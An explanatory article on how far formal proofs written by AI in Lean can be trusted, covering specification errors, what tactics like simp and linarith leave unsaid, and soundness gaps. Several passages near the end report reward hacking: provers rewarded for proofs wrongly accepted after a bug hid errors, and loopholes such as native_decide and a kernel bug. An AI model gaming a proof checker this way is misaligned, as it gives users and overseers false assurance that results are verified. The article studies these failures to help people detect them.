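# How Far to Trust AI-Generated Formal Proofs: Simplification Tactics, Specification Errors and Physical Claims

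## What does a proof assistant check, and what does it leave to the reader?

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks mathematics written as code. The code contains definitions, theorems and proofs, and the program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean's users get most of their mathematics from Mathlib, a community library. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to the mathematician Thomas Hales in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Users can cite the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality from Mathlib, for example, instead of proving it again.

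Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work, by Hales's count. AI systems have made the process much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a 13-million-line Lean proof of that theorem, which the company's model, Claude, had written in 11 days. Hardly anyone will read all those lines, and nobody needs to read them to find out whether the reasoning holds. Somebody does still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

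### The parts of a formal proof

Take the sentence "every prime greater than 2 is odd", an example from a July 2026 university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. In Lean, with a proof, it can look like this:

```lean
theorem prime_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : 2 < p) : Odd p := by
  apply hp.odd_of_ne_two
  omega
```

Everything before `:= by` is part of the formal statement. The piece `p : ℕ` introduces a natural number p. The next two pieces are hypotheses, the assumptions of the theorem, and each has a label so that the proof can refer to it. `hp` is the assumption that p is prime, and `h` is the assumption that p is greater than 2. The conclusion, `Odd p`, comes after the last colon. Mathlib defines p as odd if p = 2m + 1 for some m. With a different definition of `Odd`, the same line of code would state a different theorem, so the definitions are also part of the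 formal statement.

The two lines below are the proof script. Each is a tactic, a command that builds part of the proof automatically. `apply hp.odd_of_ne_two` uses the Mathlib theorem that every prime other than 2 is odd, which leaves a smaller goal, `p ≠ 2`. `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, proves that goal from `2 < p`.

As the tactics run, they assemble a proof term, a single expression containing the complete proof. A short proof term for this theorem is `hp.odd_of_ne_two h.ne'`, which applies the library theorem to the two hypotheses (`h.ne'` turns 2 < p into p ≠ 2). Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then checks the proof term against the formal statement. Because of this check, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a bug in a tactic should at worst produce a confusing error message, not an incorrect proof.

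Lean can also compile code, or process it without an error, when part of the proof is missing. The placeholder `sorry` stands in for a proof not yet written. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, a beginner's introduction, starts with `theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`. Lean would accept 2 = 5 in the same way, with a warning. Users may also add their own axioms, which are statements that Lean takes as given. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* shows that after the line `axiom false_is_true : False`, a user can prove 2 = 5 in one more line.

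The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms (`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`). If the list includes `sorryAx`, there is a gap in the proof or in a theorem it uses. The command is worth running even when the editor shows blue check marks next to a theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that these marks appear even if an earlier theorem that the proof uses contains a `sorry`. A proof counts as accepted once the kernel has checked it and the list contains neither `sorryAx` nor any other axiom beyond the standard three.

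The last term is autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into formal code by an AI system, as from the sentence about primes to the code above. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two jobs that the word covers. The first is to prove a formal statement that somebody has already translated correctly. Success can be tested mechanically, because the proof assistant either accepts the proof or rejects it. The second is to translate a whole text, including its definitions and statements, without changing what it means, and no mechanical test exists for that. An AI system that chooses the statement as well as the proof can therefore get its proof accepted by changing the meaning of the statement.

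### From a claim to a verdict

The distance between a claim and its accepted proof is longest in physics. Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *AxQM*, which is a collection of formal proof tasks from a quantum computing textbook, use an elementary example to discuss it: a particle that starts from rest under constant acceleration travels a distance that grows with the square of the time. A faithful formal statement, one that says the same as the sentence, needs a trajectory x that obeys the equation of motion. It could read:

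```lean
theorem distance_from_rest (x v : ℝ → ℝ) (a : ℝ)
    (hx : ∀ t, HasDerivAt x (v t) t)   -- velocity v is the rate of change of x
    (hv : ∀ t, HasDerivAt v a t)       -- acceleration a is the rate of change of v
    (hx0 : x 0 = 0) (hv0 : v 0 = 0) :
    ∀ t, x t = a * t ^ 2 / 2
```

Six stages lie between the moving object and Lean's answer.

| Stage | Example | How one gets there |
|---|---|---|
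| Physical claim | A cart that speeds up steadily from rest goes four times as far in twice the time | Observation or theory |
| Ordinary mathematics | If x″ = a, x(0) = 0 and x′(0) = 0, then x(t) = ½at² | Someone decides to treat the cart as a point with constant acceleration |
| Formal statement | The Lean code above | A person or an AI system translates |
| Proof script | Tactics that show that v(t) − at never changes, and then that x(t) − ½at² never changes | A person or an AI system searches |
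| Proof term | The complete proof as one expression | Lean runs the tactics |
| Verdict | Accepted or rejected | The kernel checks the proof term against the formal statement |

The kernel certifies only the last step. The two steps before it don't need certifying, because a clumsy script, or one that a language model found by trial and error, does no harm if the resulting proof term is valid. But no later step in the table makes up for a mistake in the translation into code or the choice of a model, because the proof term proves whatever the code states, and the code does not mention the cart.

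Yin and colleagues think physics is more exposed to this problem than mathematics. The objects in a mathematical text are already mathematical, and usually have a clear chain of definitions behind them. Physics texts switch between a physical object and the mathematical object that models it, often using the same name for both. No proof assistant can check, even in principle, whether the mathematical object correctly models the physical one.

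### A statement that is false, and a statement that is wrong

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has led a community effort to formalize the theorem, gives a plausible Lean version in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November post on his blog. Apart from the order of the variables, it is this:

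```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The code compiles, but the statement it defines is false because Lean's natural numbers, `ℕ`, include 0. With a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0. Every exponent has counterexamples, since 0ⁿ + bⁿ = bⁿ for any b. Lean accepts the code because the keyword `def` only names a statement, without asserting that it is true. The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, give the example of 2 + 2 = 5, which can be defined and named in Lean but not proved.

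The repair is to add three hypotheses, `0 < a`, `0 < b` and `0 < c`. The final theorem in Anthropic's proof includes all three. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) prints that theorem in full.

Buzzard's mistake is fairly benign because it makes a proof impossible. Leaving out the three hypotheses made the statement too strong to be true, and in a sound system a false statement has no proof. An author who tries to prove it gets stuck and, with luck, finds out why. Anthropic's AI agents looked for such mistakes in advance. Before they worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* this caught several false statements early.

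A mistake in formalization can also leave the statement true. Yin and colleagues give a very simple example, in which someone formalizes "one plus one is equal to two" as `One + One = Two` but defines both `One` and `Two` as the number 0. Once Lean unfolds the definitions, the goal is 0 + 0 = 0, which the one-word proof `rfl` ("both sides are the same thing") proves. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, even though the theorem isn't about the numbers one and two.

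The wrong statement was provable only because both definitions were wrong. If `One` had been correctly defined as 1 and only `Two` had been wrong, the goal would have been 1 + 1 = 0, no proof would have gone through, and the author would have rechecked the definitions. A statement that is true but wrong is harder to catch than a false one like the bad version of Fermat, because the attempt to prove it succeeds, probably sooner than the author expected.

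Both examples contain a specification error, a difference between the formal statement and the intended claim (what the author meant the theorem to say). Proof checking stops specification errors that make the statement false, but not those that leave it true, including any that make it much easier to prove than the intended claim.

A reader spots the error at once in examples this small, but real statements can rest on a great deal of code. When Buzzard wrote his post, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. He also discusses the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups and which the company Axiom announced as formally proved. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had yet to meet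 anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

That inference is stronger than it may sound, though it has the same asymmetry. Suppose the theorem has its usual form, that every finite simple group is on a given list. If a faulty definition replaced one sporadic group with some other group, the true one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the proof could not have succeeded. A successful proof is therefore good evidence against that kind of error. It is no evidence against a definition so loose that it lets extra groups onto the list, because the theorem would then be weaker but still true.

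For Fermat's Last Theorem, the reader has much less to check. According to Anthropic, the only Lean code humans wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. A separate tool called comparator confirmed that the proved theorem matches Mathlib's statement, which Mathlib's maintainers had already checked against the ordinary theorem. A reader can therefore find out what the 13 million lines prove by reading one short statement built from addition, powers and natural numbers.

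### Three separate questions

When an author reports that a result "has been checked in Lean", readers may take this to mean that the formal statement is true, that it expresses the intended claim, or that the intended claim is true of the world.

An accepted proof establishes only that the formal statement is true. It does so with about as much certainty as mathematics allows, barring a fault in the kernel (Lean has had one, which Buzzard mentions). A person has to read the statement and its definitions next to the original text to judge whether the statement expresses the intended claim. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and leave checking for it to the human. Physical claims, unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, always have to be true of the world as well, and checking that takes measurements.

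The answers can differ in any combination. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem formalizes a true claim as a false statement, while `One + One = Two`, with its two zeros, is true but doesn't express the true claim it was meant to. Someone could also take the theorem about constant acceleration, set a to the strength of gravity, and offer it as a law for how a feather falls through air. The proof assistant would accept the proof, and the code would match exactly what its author meant, but the feather would land later than predicted because air resistance keeps its acceleration from staying constant. The error would be in the hypothesis `hv`, and timing a falling feather would reveal it.

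## How do simplification tactics close a goal, and what do they leave unsaid?

The proof of `One + One = Two` took a single word, `rfl`, because both sides of the goal reduced to 0. In most goals the two sides don't match so readily, but Lean has tactics that rewrite or calculate until they do, so a proof script can still be as short as `by simp` or `by ring`. Expert users often write such scripts. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, counted 325,454 tactic steps in 79,910 Mathlib proofs. `simp` accounted for 11.2% of the steps, second only to the plainer rewriting tactic `rw` at 16.9%, and 39.2% of the proofs had one step.

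### Rewriting with simp

`simp` works from equations that library authors have proved as lemmas and tagged `@[simp]`, such as x + 0 = x. Mathlib has over ten thousand of these lemmas, according to *Simp*, a Lean community guide to the tactic. `simp` uses each one only from left to right, replacing x + 0 with x but never the reverse, so authors are supposed to put the simpler expression on the right.

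The tactic works from the innermost parts of an expression outwards. It makes three rewrites on the goal (x + 0) * 1 = x.

| Rewrite | Lemma | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| x + 0 becomes x | `add_zero` | x * 1 = x |
| x * 1 becomes x | `mul_one` | x = x |
| x = x becomes True | `eq_self` | True |

If `simp` rewrites a goal to `True`, it closes the goal. If the rewriting stops earlier, the user has to prove the simplified goal by other means.

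Some lemmas hold only under a condition. For example, the maximum of a and b is a if b ≤ a. Before `simp` uses such a lemma, it has to prove the condition, normally by more simplification. If that fails, it leaves the expression unchanged. In an example from the Lean community's guide, `simp` is given only the lemma about maxima and cannot prove that the maximum of 1 and 0 is 1, because it has no way to prove 0 ≤ 1. The user can solve this by naming a second tactic to prove side conditions.

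`simp` may also miss a rule stated in terms of n ≠ 0 if the available hypothesis is 0 < n, and it does not unfold most definitions unless the user lists them. The order of rewriting can affect the result, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Simp Normal Forms*. None of this endangers soundness, but it makes it hard to predict from the script alone what `simp` will do.

`simpa using h`, a relative of `simp`, simplifies both the goal and the fact `h`, and succeeds if they become the same. In the guide's example, `h` is the fact that n + 1 − 1 ≠ 0 and the goal is n + 1 ≠ 1, and both reduce to n ≠ 0. This is convenient when the two differ only in notation. But if `h` is one of the theorem's own hypotheses and `simpa using h` is the entire proof, then the theorem only restates that hypothesis in another notation, and a reader should ask whether the author meant to assume it.

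`simp_all` simplifies every hypothesis along with the goal, uses the results on one another, and repeats until nothing changes. It can therefore finish in two quite different ways. The goal may become `True`, or a hypothesis may become `False`, from which anything follows:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) (h : n + 1 = 0) : n = 37 := by
  simp_all
```

No natural number satisfies `h`, so `simp_all` reduces it to `False` and closes the goal without using the number 37. A reader who sees only `simp_all` cannot tell whether the proof relied on a contradictory hypothesis.

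### Calculating with ring, norm_num and field_simp

`ring` proves equations between polynomials. It multiplies out the brackets on each side, sorts the variables within each product, collects like terms and compares the results. For (x + 1)(x − 1) = x² − 1, the left side expands to x² − x + x − 1, the middle terms cancel, and the sides match. `ring` doesn't search for a proof, and the user doesn't have to say which rules of algebra to apply.

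Sorting the variables only makes sense if xy = yx, so `ring` requires a number system in which multiplication commutes. For matrices A and B, which don't generally commute, (A + B)² expands to A² + AB + BA + B², and `ring` will not prove that it equals A² + 2AB + B². If an author declares A and B as real numbers, however, `ring` proves the second formula at once. That is fine if they are numbers. But if they stand for the position and momentum operators of quantum mechanics, which do not commute, the same declaration also lets `ring` prove AB − BA = 0, which contradicts one of the theory's basic equations. The proof script is the single word `ring` in either case, so a reader can see the difference only in the types declared in the statement.

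`norm_num` evaluates numerical expressions. It can prove that 2¹⁰ = 1024, that 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, or that 101 is prime, and it also runs `simp`. `field_simp` clears denominators. Given 1/a + 1/b = (a + b)/(ab), it multiplies through to get b + a = a + b, which `ring` can prove. This multiplication is valid only if a and b are nonzero, so `field_simp` needs proofs of a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0, which it takes from the hypotheses or tries to derive. If the author forgot to state these hypotheses, the denominators remain, which is a useful hint that something is missing.

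This hint is sometimes missing. Lean's newer general-purpose tactic, `grind`, combines several solvers that share a growing list of known facts. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Reference* shows `grind` proving 1/a + 1/(2a) = 3/(2a) without assuming that a ≠ 0. The equation holds even at a = 0, because Lean assigns 1/0 the default value 0.

In practice, proofs use these tactics in sequence. Imperial College London's teaching page *simp* proves by induction that the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1 add up to n(n − 1)/2. For n = 0, `simp` closes the goal because an empty sum is 0. For the step from n to n + 1, `simp` simplifies the equation, then `ring` does the algebra.

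### Adding up inequalities with linarith and nlinarith

`linarith` handles linear inequalities, in which variables are multiplied only by fixed numbers. It proves them by contradiction. Here is a small case:

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (h₁ : 2 * x + y ≤ 7) (h₂ : 1 ≤ y) : x ≤ 3 := by
  linarith
```

The tactic adds the negation of the goal, 3 < x, to the hypotheses. It then moves all terms to the left side of each inequality and looks for nonnegative multipliers that make the variables cancel.

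| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + y − 7 ≤ 0 | `h₁` | 1 |
| 1 − y ≤ 0 | `h₂` | 1 |
| 3 − x < 0 | The opposite of the goal | 2 |

With these multipliers the left sides sum to 0, and since one of the inequalities is strict, the total is 0 < 0. That is impossible, so x ≤ 3. Over the real or rational numbers the search is complete, so `linarith` finds a contradiction whenever the linear inequalities contain one.

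Mathlib's documentation calls the program that looks for the multipliers an "untrusted oracle". Its output doesn't have to be trusted because `linarith` uses the multipliers to build an ordinary proof term, which the kernel checks, so wrong multipliers would make the proof fail.

If the author had mistakenly added a third hypothesis, y ≤ 0, it would contradict 1 ≤ y, and `linarith` could derive a contradiction without using the opposite of the goal. It would still prove x ≤ 3, but it would also prove x ≤ −100 with the same one-word script.

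`nlinarith` extends the method to some nonlinear problems. Before the search, it multiplies pairs of known inequalities and adds facts about squares, then treats terms such as a² and ab as separate variables. To prove 2ab ≤ a² + b², for example, it can use (a − b)² ≥ 0, which expands to 0 ≤ a² − 2ab + b². Adding this to the negation of the goal, a² + b² < 2ab, again gives 0 < 0. Users often supply the helpful square themselves, as in `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]`, and a reader can understand most of the proof from such a hint.

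### What a one-word proof leaves out

The earlier goal, (x + 0) * 1 = x, is simple enough to prove in several styles side by side:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) : (x + 0) * 1 = x := by
  simp

example (x : ℝ) : (x + 0) * 1 = x := by
  simp?    -- Lean suggests: simp only [add_zero, mul_one]

example (x : ℝ) : (x + 0) * 1 = x := by
  simp only [add_zero, mul_one]

example (x : ℝ) : (x + 0) * 1 = x := by
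  calc (x + 0) * 1
    _ = x * 1 := by rw [add_zero]
    _ = x     := by rw [mul_one]
```

The bare `simp` doesn't show which of ten thousand lemmas did the work. `simp?` proves the goal in the same way but also prints the lemmas it used, in the form of a `simp only` command that the author can paste into the script. `simp only` is restricted to the lemmas on its list. The list still doesn't show where each lemma applied or what the goal looked like in between, and *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) describes the command as more powerful but less precise than `rw`. The `calc` proof is closest to what a mathematician would write on paper, with every intermediate expression and a reason for each step. (An author can also justify every line of a `calc` proof with `by simp`, in which case the reader gets the expressions but not the reasons.)

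All four versions prove the same formal statement, and for this statement nobody needs the extra detail. It becomes useful when the statement is wrong. Kirchhoff's current law says that the currents flowing into a junction of wires add up to zero, counting outward flow as negative. Someone who wants to state it for a junction of ten wires might write this:

```lean
theorem current_law (I : ℕ → ℝ) :
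    ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 10 1, I i = 0 := by
  simp
```

`Finset.Icc a b` is the set of whole numbers from a to b. Here the ends are swapped, and there are no whole numbers from 10 up to 1, so the sum is empty and equals 0 whatever the currents are. With the ends in the right order, the statement would be false without an added hypothesis about charge, because ten arbitrary numbers need not add up to zero.

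`simp` closes the goal with the same fact about empty sums that the induction proof used. If the author had written `simp?`, the suggested list would have included `Finset.sum_empty`, the lemma that a sum over nothing is zero, which a reader wouldn't expect in an argument about electric currents. The script shows neither this lemma nor the fact that the proof used no physical assumption.

A `linarith` call doesn't show the multipliers used to combine the hypotheses with the negated goal. If the negated goal's multiplier is zero, the hypotheses contradict each other, and the goal was irrelevant to the proof.

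The proof term still contains every lemma and every use of a hypothesis, and a program can extract them. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) did this for several collections of Lean proofs and counted, among other things, the hypotheses that no later step uses. In the median Mathlib project 8% of hypotheses go unused, compared with 12% in a library of AI-written mathematics from OpenAI and 14% in human research projects. Unused hypotheses are evidently normal, so a single one is weak evidence of a mistake. It is stronger evidence when the unused hypothesis is a physical law and the theorem is supposed to be a consequence of that law.

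### Why AI systems try one tactic after another

AI-written scripts often contain a fallback chain, a list of tactics for Lean to try in order until one of them closes the goal:

```lean
first
  | (simp; done)
  | (ring; done)
  | nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

`done` makes an attempt fail unless it has closed the goal. A chain like this leaves out even more than a bare `simp`, because the finished file does not show which of the three tactics succeeded.

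The habit of chaining tactics makes sense given how these systems work. A typical system writes some code, runs Lean on it, feeds any error message back to the language model and repeats. *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) gives this loop as a formula that ends at the first version of the code that compiles, followed by a separate check of the meaning by a human expert. In such a loop, the model risks little by trying a chain of tactics. If one of them works, the model can skip planning the step, and if none does, the error message shows what is left to prove.

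*SorryDB* (2026) tests AI systems on goals that people had left as `sorry` in real Lean projects, and it includes a baseline that only tries standard tactics. The language models cost between about $171 and $5,614 to run, while the tactics used no tokens. Among the single tactics, `exact?`, which searches for a library lemma that closes the goal directly, solved the most goals that no other tactic could, but most of these were exercises in teaching material. `grind` came second and was useful across a wider range of projects.

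Training also encourages provers to use automated tactics such as `nlinarith`. Developers commonly train provers by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a theorem and receives a reward when Lean accepts one. If acceptance is all that counts, a proof by `nlinarith` receives the same reward as a careful forty-line argument, and the model has to get far fewer words right. Such a reward doesn't favour short proofs as such, though, because a proof with twenty needless steps receives the same reward.

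*FormalMATH*, a benchmark from May 2025, reports that the provers it tested relied heavily on `simp`, `linarith` and `aesop`, a tactic that searches for a proof by trying a set of rules. They also called `nlinarith` on problems it could not handle. `nlinarith` can handle quadratic expressions and some simple facts about order, but often only after the prover has cleared the denominators and put the goal in a standard form. The provers tended to skip these steps, and the attempt failed. Those systems are old by now, and failed attempts don't harm readers, who never see them.

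### How much automation do AI-written proofs contain?

More recent data come from successful proofs. Aryal randomly sampled 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library, with about 36,000 theorems, compiled them against the same version of Mathlib, and compared their proof terms with Mathlib's own. Aryal also compared them with a smaller set of human research projects written to prove particular results. "Automation" here means tactics such as `ring` and `omega` that write a certificate, a ready-made proof of their answer, into the proof term. It does not include `simp`.

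| | Mathlib | OpenAI | Human research projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that call automation | 4% | 21% | – |
| Share of proof steps that lie inside certificates | 9% | 32% | – |
| Theorems with an unusual amount of "closing by evaluating numerals" | 0.6% | 8.4% | 11.2% |
| Theorems with an unusual amount of "normalizing, then closing" | 0.9% | 13.5% | 12.8% |
| Proofs that would be smaller without their intermediate claims | 13% | 40% | 26% |

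("Unusual" means more than two standard deviations above Mathlib's average.)

OpenAI's proofs call automation about five times as often as Mathlib's, but they use the kind of rewriting that `simp` and `rw` produce about as much as Mathlib does. The data therefore don't support the idea that AI systems use `simp` for everything. The human research projects also reduce a goal to a standard form and close it there just as often as OpenAI's proofs do. Mathlib may be the exception, since its contributors polish each proof for others to reuse, which people who want to establish one particular result have less reason to do. The comparison also doesn't control for subject matter, and some subjects involve more arithmetic than others.

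The last row of the table shows that AI-written proofs can be wordy. They include many intermediate claims that save no work. Aryal's typical example has the form `have h : a = b := by omega`, which states an arithmetical fact that the proof establishes in one word and uses once. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) found the same tendency in four other AI-generated libraries. These contain 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem, against 0.21 to 0.64 in three human-written libraries. Their median proofs are also longer, at 22 to 49 tokens (words and symbols of code) against 10 to 17. The libraries' purpose may again explain part of the gap, because Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs has 0.89 claims per theorem.

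The one-word tactic in an AI-written proof often closes a small step inside a long script, and less often makes up the whole proof. This lets readers see the intermediate claims, but it also gives them more to read, much of it irrelevant.

Results from other systems show how much the style depends on circumstances. In *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), a language model formalized a topology textbook in Isabelle, another proof assistant, under standing instructions that forbade unrestricted automation. It used the broad tactic `auto` only 576 times, compared with 4,608 times for `simp` and 8,879 for `blast`, a tactic for logical reasoning, and it wrote out over 16,000 named intermediate steps. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of the same 341 theorems about seL4, a formally verified operating system. The AI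 proofs used nearly the same number of proof methods and cited facts on average as the human ones (6.018 and 6.123). However, the comparison covers only theorems that the AI system managed to prove, which may have been the easier ones.

### Do short proofs make errors harder to find?

The argument for this view is that an unexpectedly easy proof can warn a person that the statement may be wrong. Someone deriving the current law by hand expects to use conservation of charge. If they finished without needing it, they would recheck the statement. `simp` closes the goal too quickly for them to notice that it wasn't needed. A human author may still be suspicious that one word proved a law of physics, but a program running the compile-and-repair loop records a success and moves on to the next goal, perhaps one of thousands.

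On the other side, writing the steps out does not stop the error. This is an explicit proof of the same faulty statement:

```lean
theorem current_law (I : ℕ → ℝ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 10 1, I i = 0 := by
  calc ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 10 1, I i
    _ = ∑ i ∈ (∅ : Finset ℕ), I i := by
        rw [Finset.Icc_eq_empty_of_lt (by norm_num : (1 : ℕ) < 10)]
    _ = 0 := by rw [Finset.sum_empty]
```

Lean accepts a proof written out in `calc` steps as readily as one that uses `simp`. The written-out version shows the empty-set symbol, `∅`, which helps if somebody reads the proof and asks why the symbol is there. An AI system that writes `calc` steps to get them accepted has no more reason to question the symbol than to question `simp`. A long proof can even remove a warning sign, because a deep theorem proved `by simp` looks suspicious at a glance, whereas sixty lines of intermediate claims look like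 hard work even if they contribute nothing.

The Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines* advise Mathlib's contributors not to replace a `simp` that finishes a goal with the longer `simp only` version, which lists the lemmas it uses, unless speed or a breakage requires it. The list would hide the few lemmas the author added on purpose among dozens of routine ones, and it would break whenever somebody renamed a lemma on it, which happens often. For a `simp` in the middle of a proof, however, the Lean Language Reference's *Terminal vs Non-Terminal Positions* recommends `simp only`, because a new library lemma could change what a bare `simp` leaves behind and break the lines after it.

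These arguments are about maintenance and don't address what a reader needs in order to trust a statement. Still, some experts do inspect the proof that a tactic finds. In a July 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the record of Lean's main chat forum, one user mentions sometimes doing this with `aesop`, in case the proof was only `rfl` or something similarly simple. The user did it to tidy the code, but the check also shows an author when a theorem was much easier to prove than it should have been.

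Aryal measured how proofs are built, as did Asher and Pellegrino, but neither study tested whether readers catch more wrong statements with one style of proof than with the other. A direct test would give reviewers the same faulty theorems, some with one-word proofs and some with explicit ones, and compare how many faults they found in each group. Without such a result, it is plausible that short scripts hide errors from the person writing the proof, but doubtful that they hide them from someone who reads it later. That reader might do better to spend the time on the statement instead of the proof.

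Short proofs are acceptable in Mathlib partly because people review every contribution, including its statements. Asher and Pellegrino define an AI-generated library as one that AI systems write with little or no line-by-line human review. In such a library, the same bare `simp` may have closed a goal that no human has read.

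## Can a tactic get a false statement accepted?

An ordinary tactic cannot get a false statement accepted, because Lean's kernel checks the proof term that the tactic builds. If a bug in `ring` or `linarith` led to a "proof" of a false statement, some step of the proof term would have to break a rule of Lean's logic, and the kernel would reject it.

Tactics do have bugs that produce invalid proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for an August release, describes one in `grind`, which could treat two ways of writing the same binary number as different numbers. In one case `grind` produced a proof that the kernel rejected. The notes for the September release, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), mention a similar fault in the handling of whole-number expressions, and the kernel stopped the bad proof in that case too.

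This protection has failed in a few ways, though, and AI systems had a part in most of the known cases.

### What the protection depends on

The Lean Language Reference's *Introduction* describes Lean's aim as combining a small kernel that other people can reimplement with the convenience of powerful automation. If the kernel is correct, the proofs it accepts are valid even when the automation has bugs.

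After a kernel bug became public in July 2026, some users suggested restricting metaprogramming, which means writing code, such as tactics, that extends Lean or controls it from inside. De Moura (2026) rejected the idea in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* because someone who wants to submit a bad proof can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad terms wherever they come from.

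This works only if the theorem reaches the kernel and its proof does not rest on an added axiom. The kernel must also apply the rules correctly, which requires a working compiler and computer, and the rules themselves must be consistent. None of the faults described below was in the rules.

### A success message without a check

The tactic `apply?` searches the library for theorems that fit the goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the proof, it leaves a gap, marked with the same placeholder that `sorry` uses, and Lean normally prints a warning. In Lean 4.9.0, the warning could disappear if the proof also contained a certain unrelated error. Lean then stopped before passing the theorem to the kernel and lost the error message too, so the user saw no errors or warnings, just as after a finished proof.

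Zhu (2025) reported this on Lean's chat forum in May 2025, in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, after finding it behind three wrong solutions from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. According to Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, one was for miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems. The other two, from a smaller version of the model, were for PutnamBench, a set of harder university-level problems. The effect on the scores was probably small. Rute expected the miniF2F result to drop by one solution, less than a percentage point.

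Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that they rewarded the model for each proof that Lean verified. If the reward program treats a proof as verified because an error message was lost, an empty proof gets the same reward as a real one, and the model learns to write more empty proofs. Rute thought it especially suspicious that the paper itself described the telltale pattern as common in the smaller model.

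Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. One fault in one model is weak evidence for such a general claim. But more cases are likely, because a model can exploit a loophole without intending to if it makes many attempts and is rewarded for those that are wrongly accepted.

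Kim Morrison, a Lean developer who replied to Zhu, called the fault a user interface bug, not a soundness bug (one that lets a false statement through the kernel). Lean had not accepted the proofs but failed to report this. It never added the theorem to its stock of proved results, so any later proof that tried to cite it failed. The original fault was gone by version 4.13. Zhu then found a variant in the then-current version, which the developers fixed for Lean 4.20.0.

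### Calculations outside the kernel

A finite calculation can settle some statements, such as whether a given number is prime. The tactic `decide` has Lean evaluate the calculation by its logical rules, and the kernel checks the result. That can be slow, so Lean also offers `native_decide`, which compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and records the answer as a new axiom:

```lean
theorem big_prime : Nat.Prime 1000003 := by
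  native_decide

#print axioms big_prime
-- the list includes an axiom with `_native` in its name
```

The kernel does not repeat the calculation, so if the compiled program gives a wrong answer, a false statement is accepted. Readers must therefore trust the compiler as well as the kernel. They must also trust any faster substitutes that library authors have supplied for particular definitions, because the compiled program runs the substitute while the theorem is about the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that compiler bugs and such substitutes have both led to proofs of `False`.

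So `native_decide` really is a tactic that can get a false statement past Lean, but it leaves a trace. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such calculation, and the axiom list shows every one. A proof with these axioms therefore doesn't count as accepted. (For `big_prime`, `norm_num` gives a proof without the extra axiom.)

How much this matters depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside honestly written tactics such as `bv_decide`, which handles fixed-length binary numbers, because the extra code is fixed and experts have vetted it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues want benchmarks to forbid `native_decide` or restrict it carefully. That seems right for a prover rewarded for every success, since it may come across a compiler bug that no honest user would.

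### Bugs in the kernel itself

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep applying one rule, halving the number if it is even and otherwise tripling it and adding one, you always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

The kernel had failed to check some of the arguments in one complicated kind of data type definition, so it could accept a badly formed definition that made a contradiction provable. The conjecture itself hardly mattered, since the same contradiction could also have proved it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

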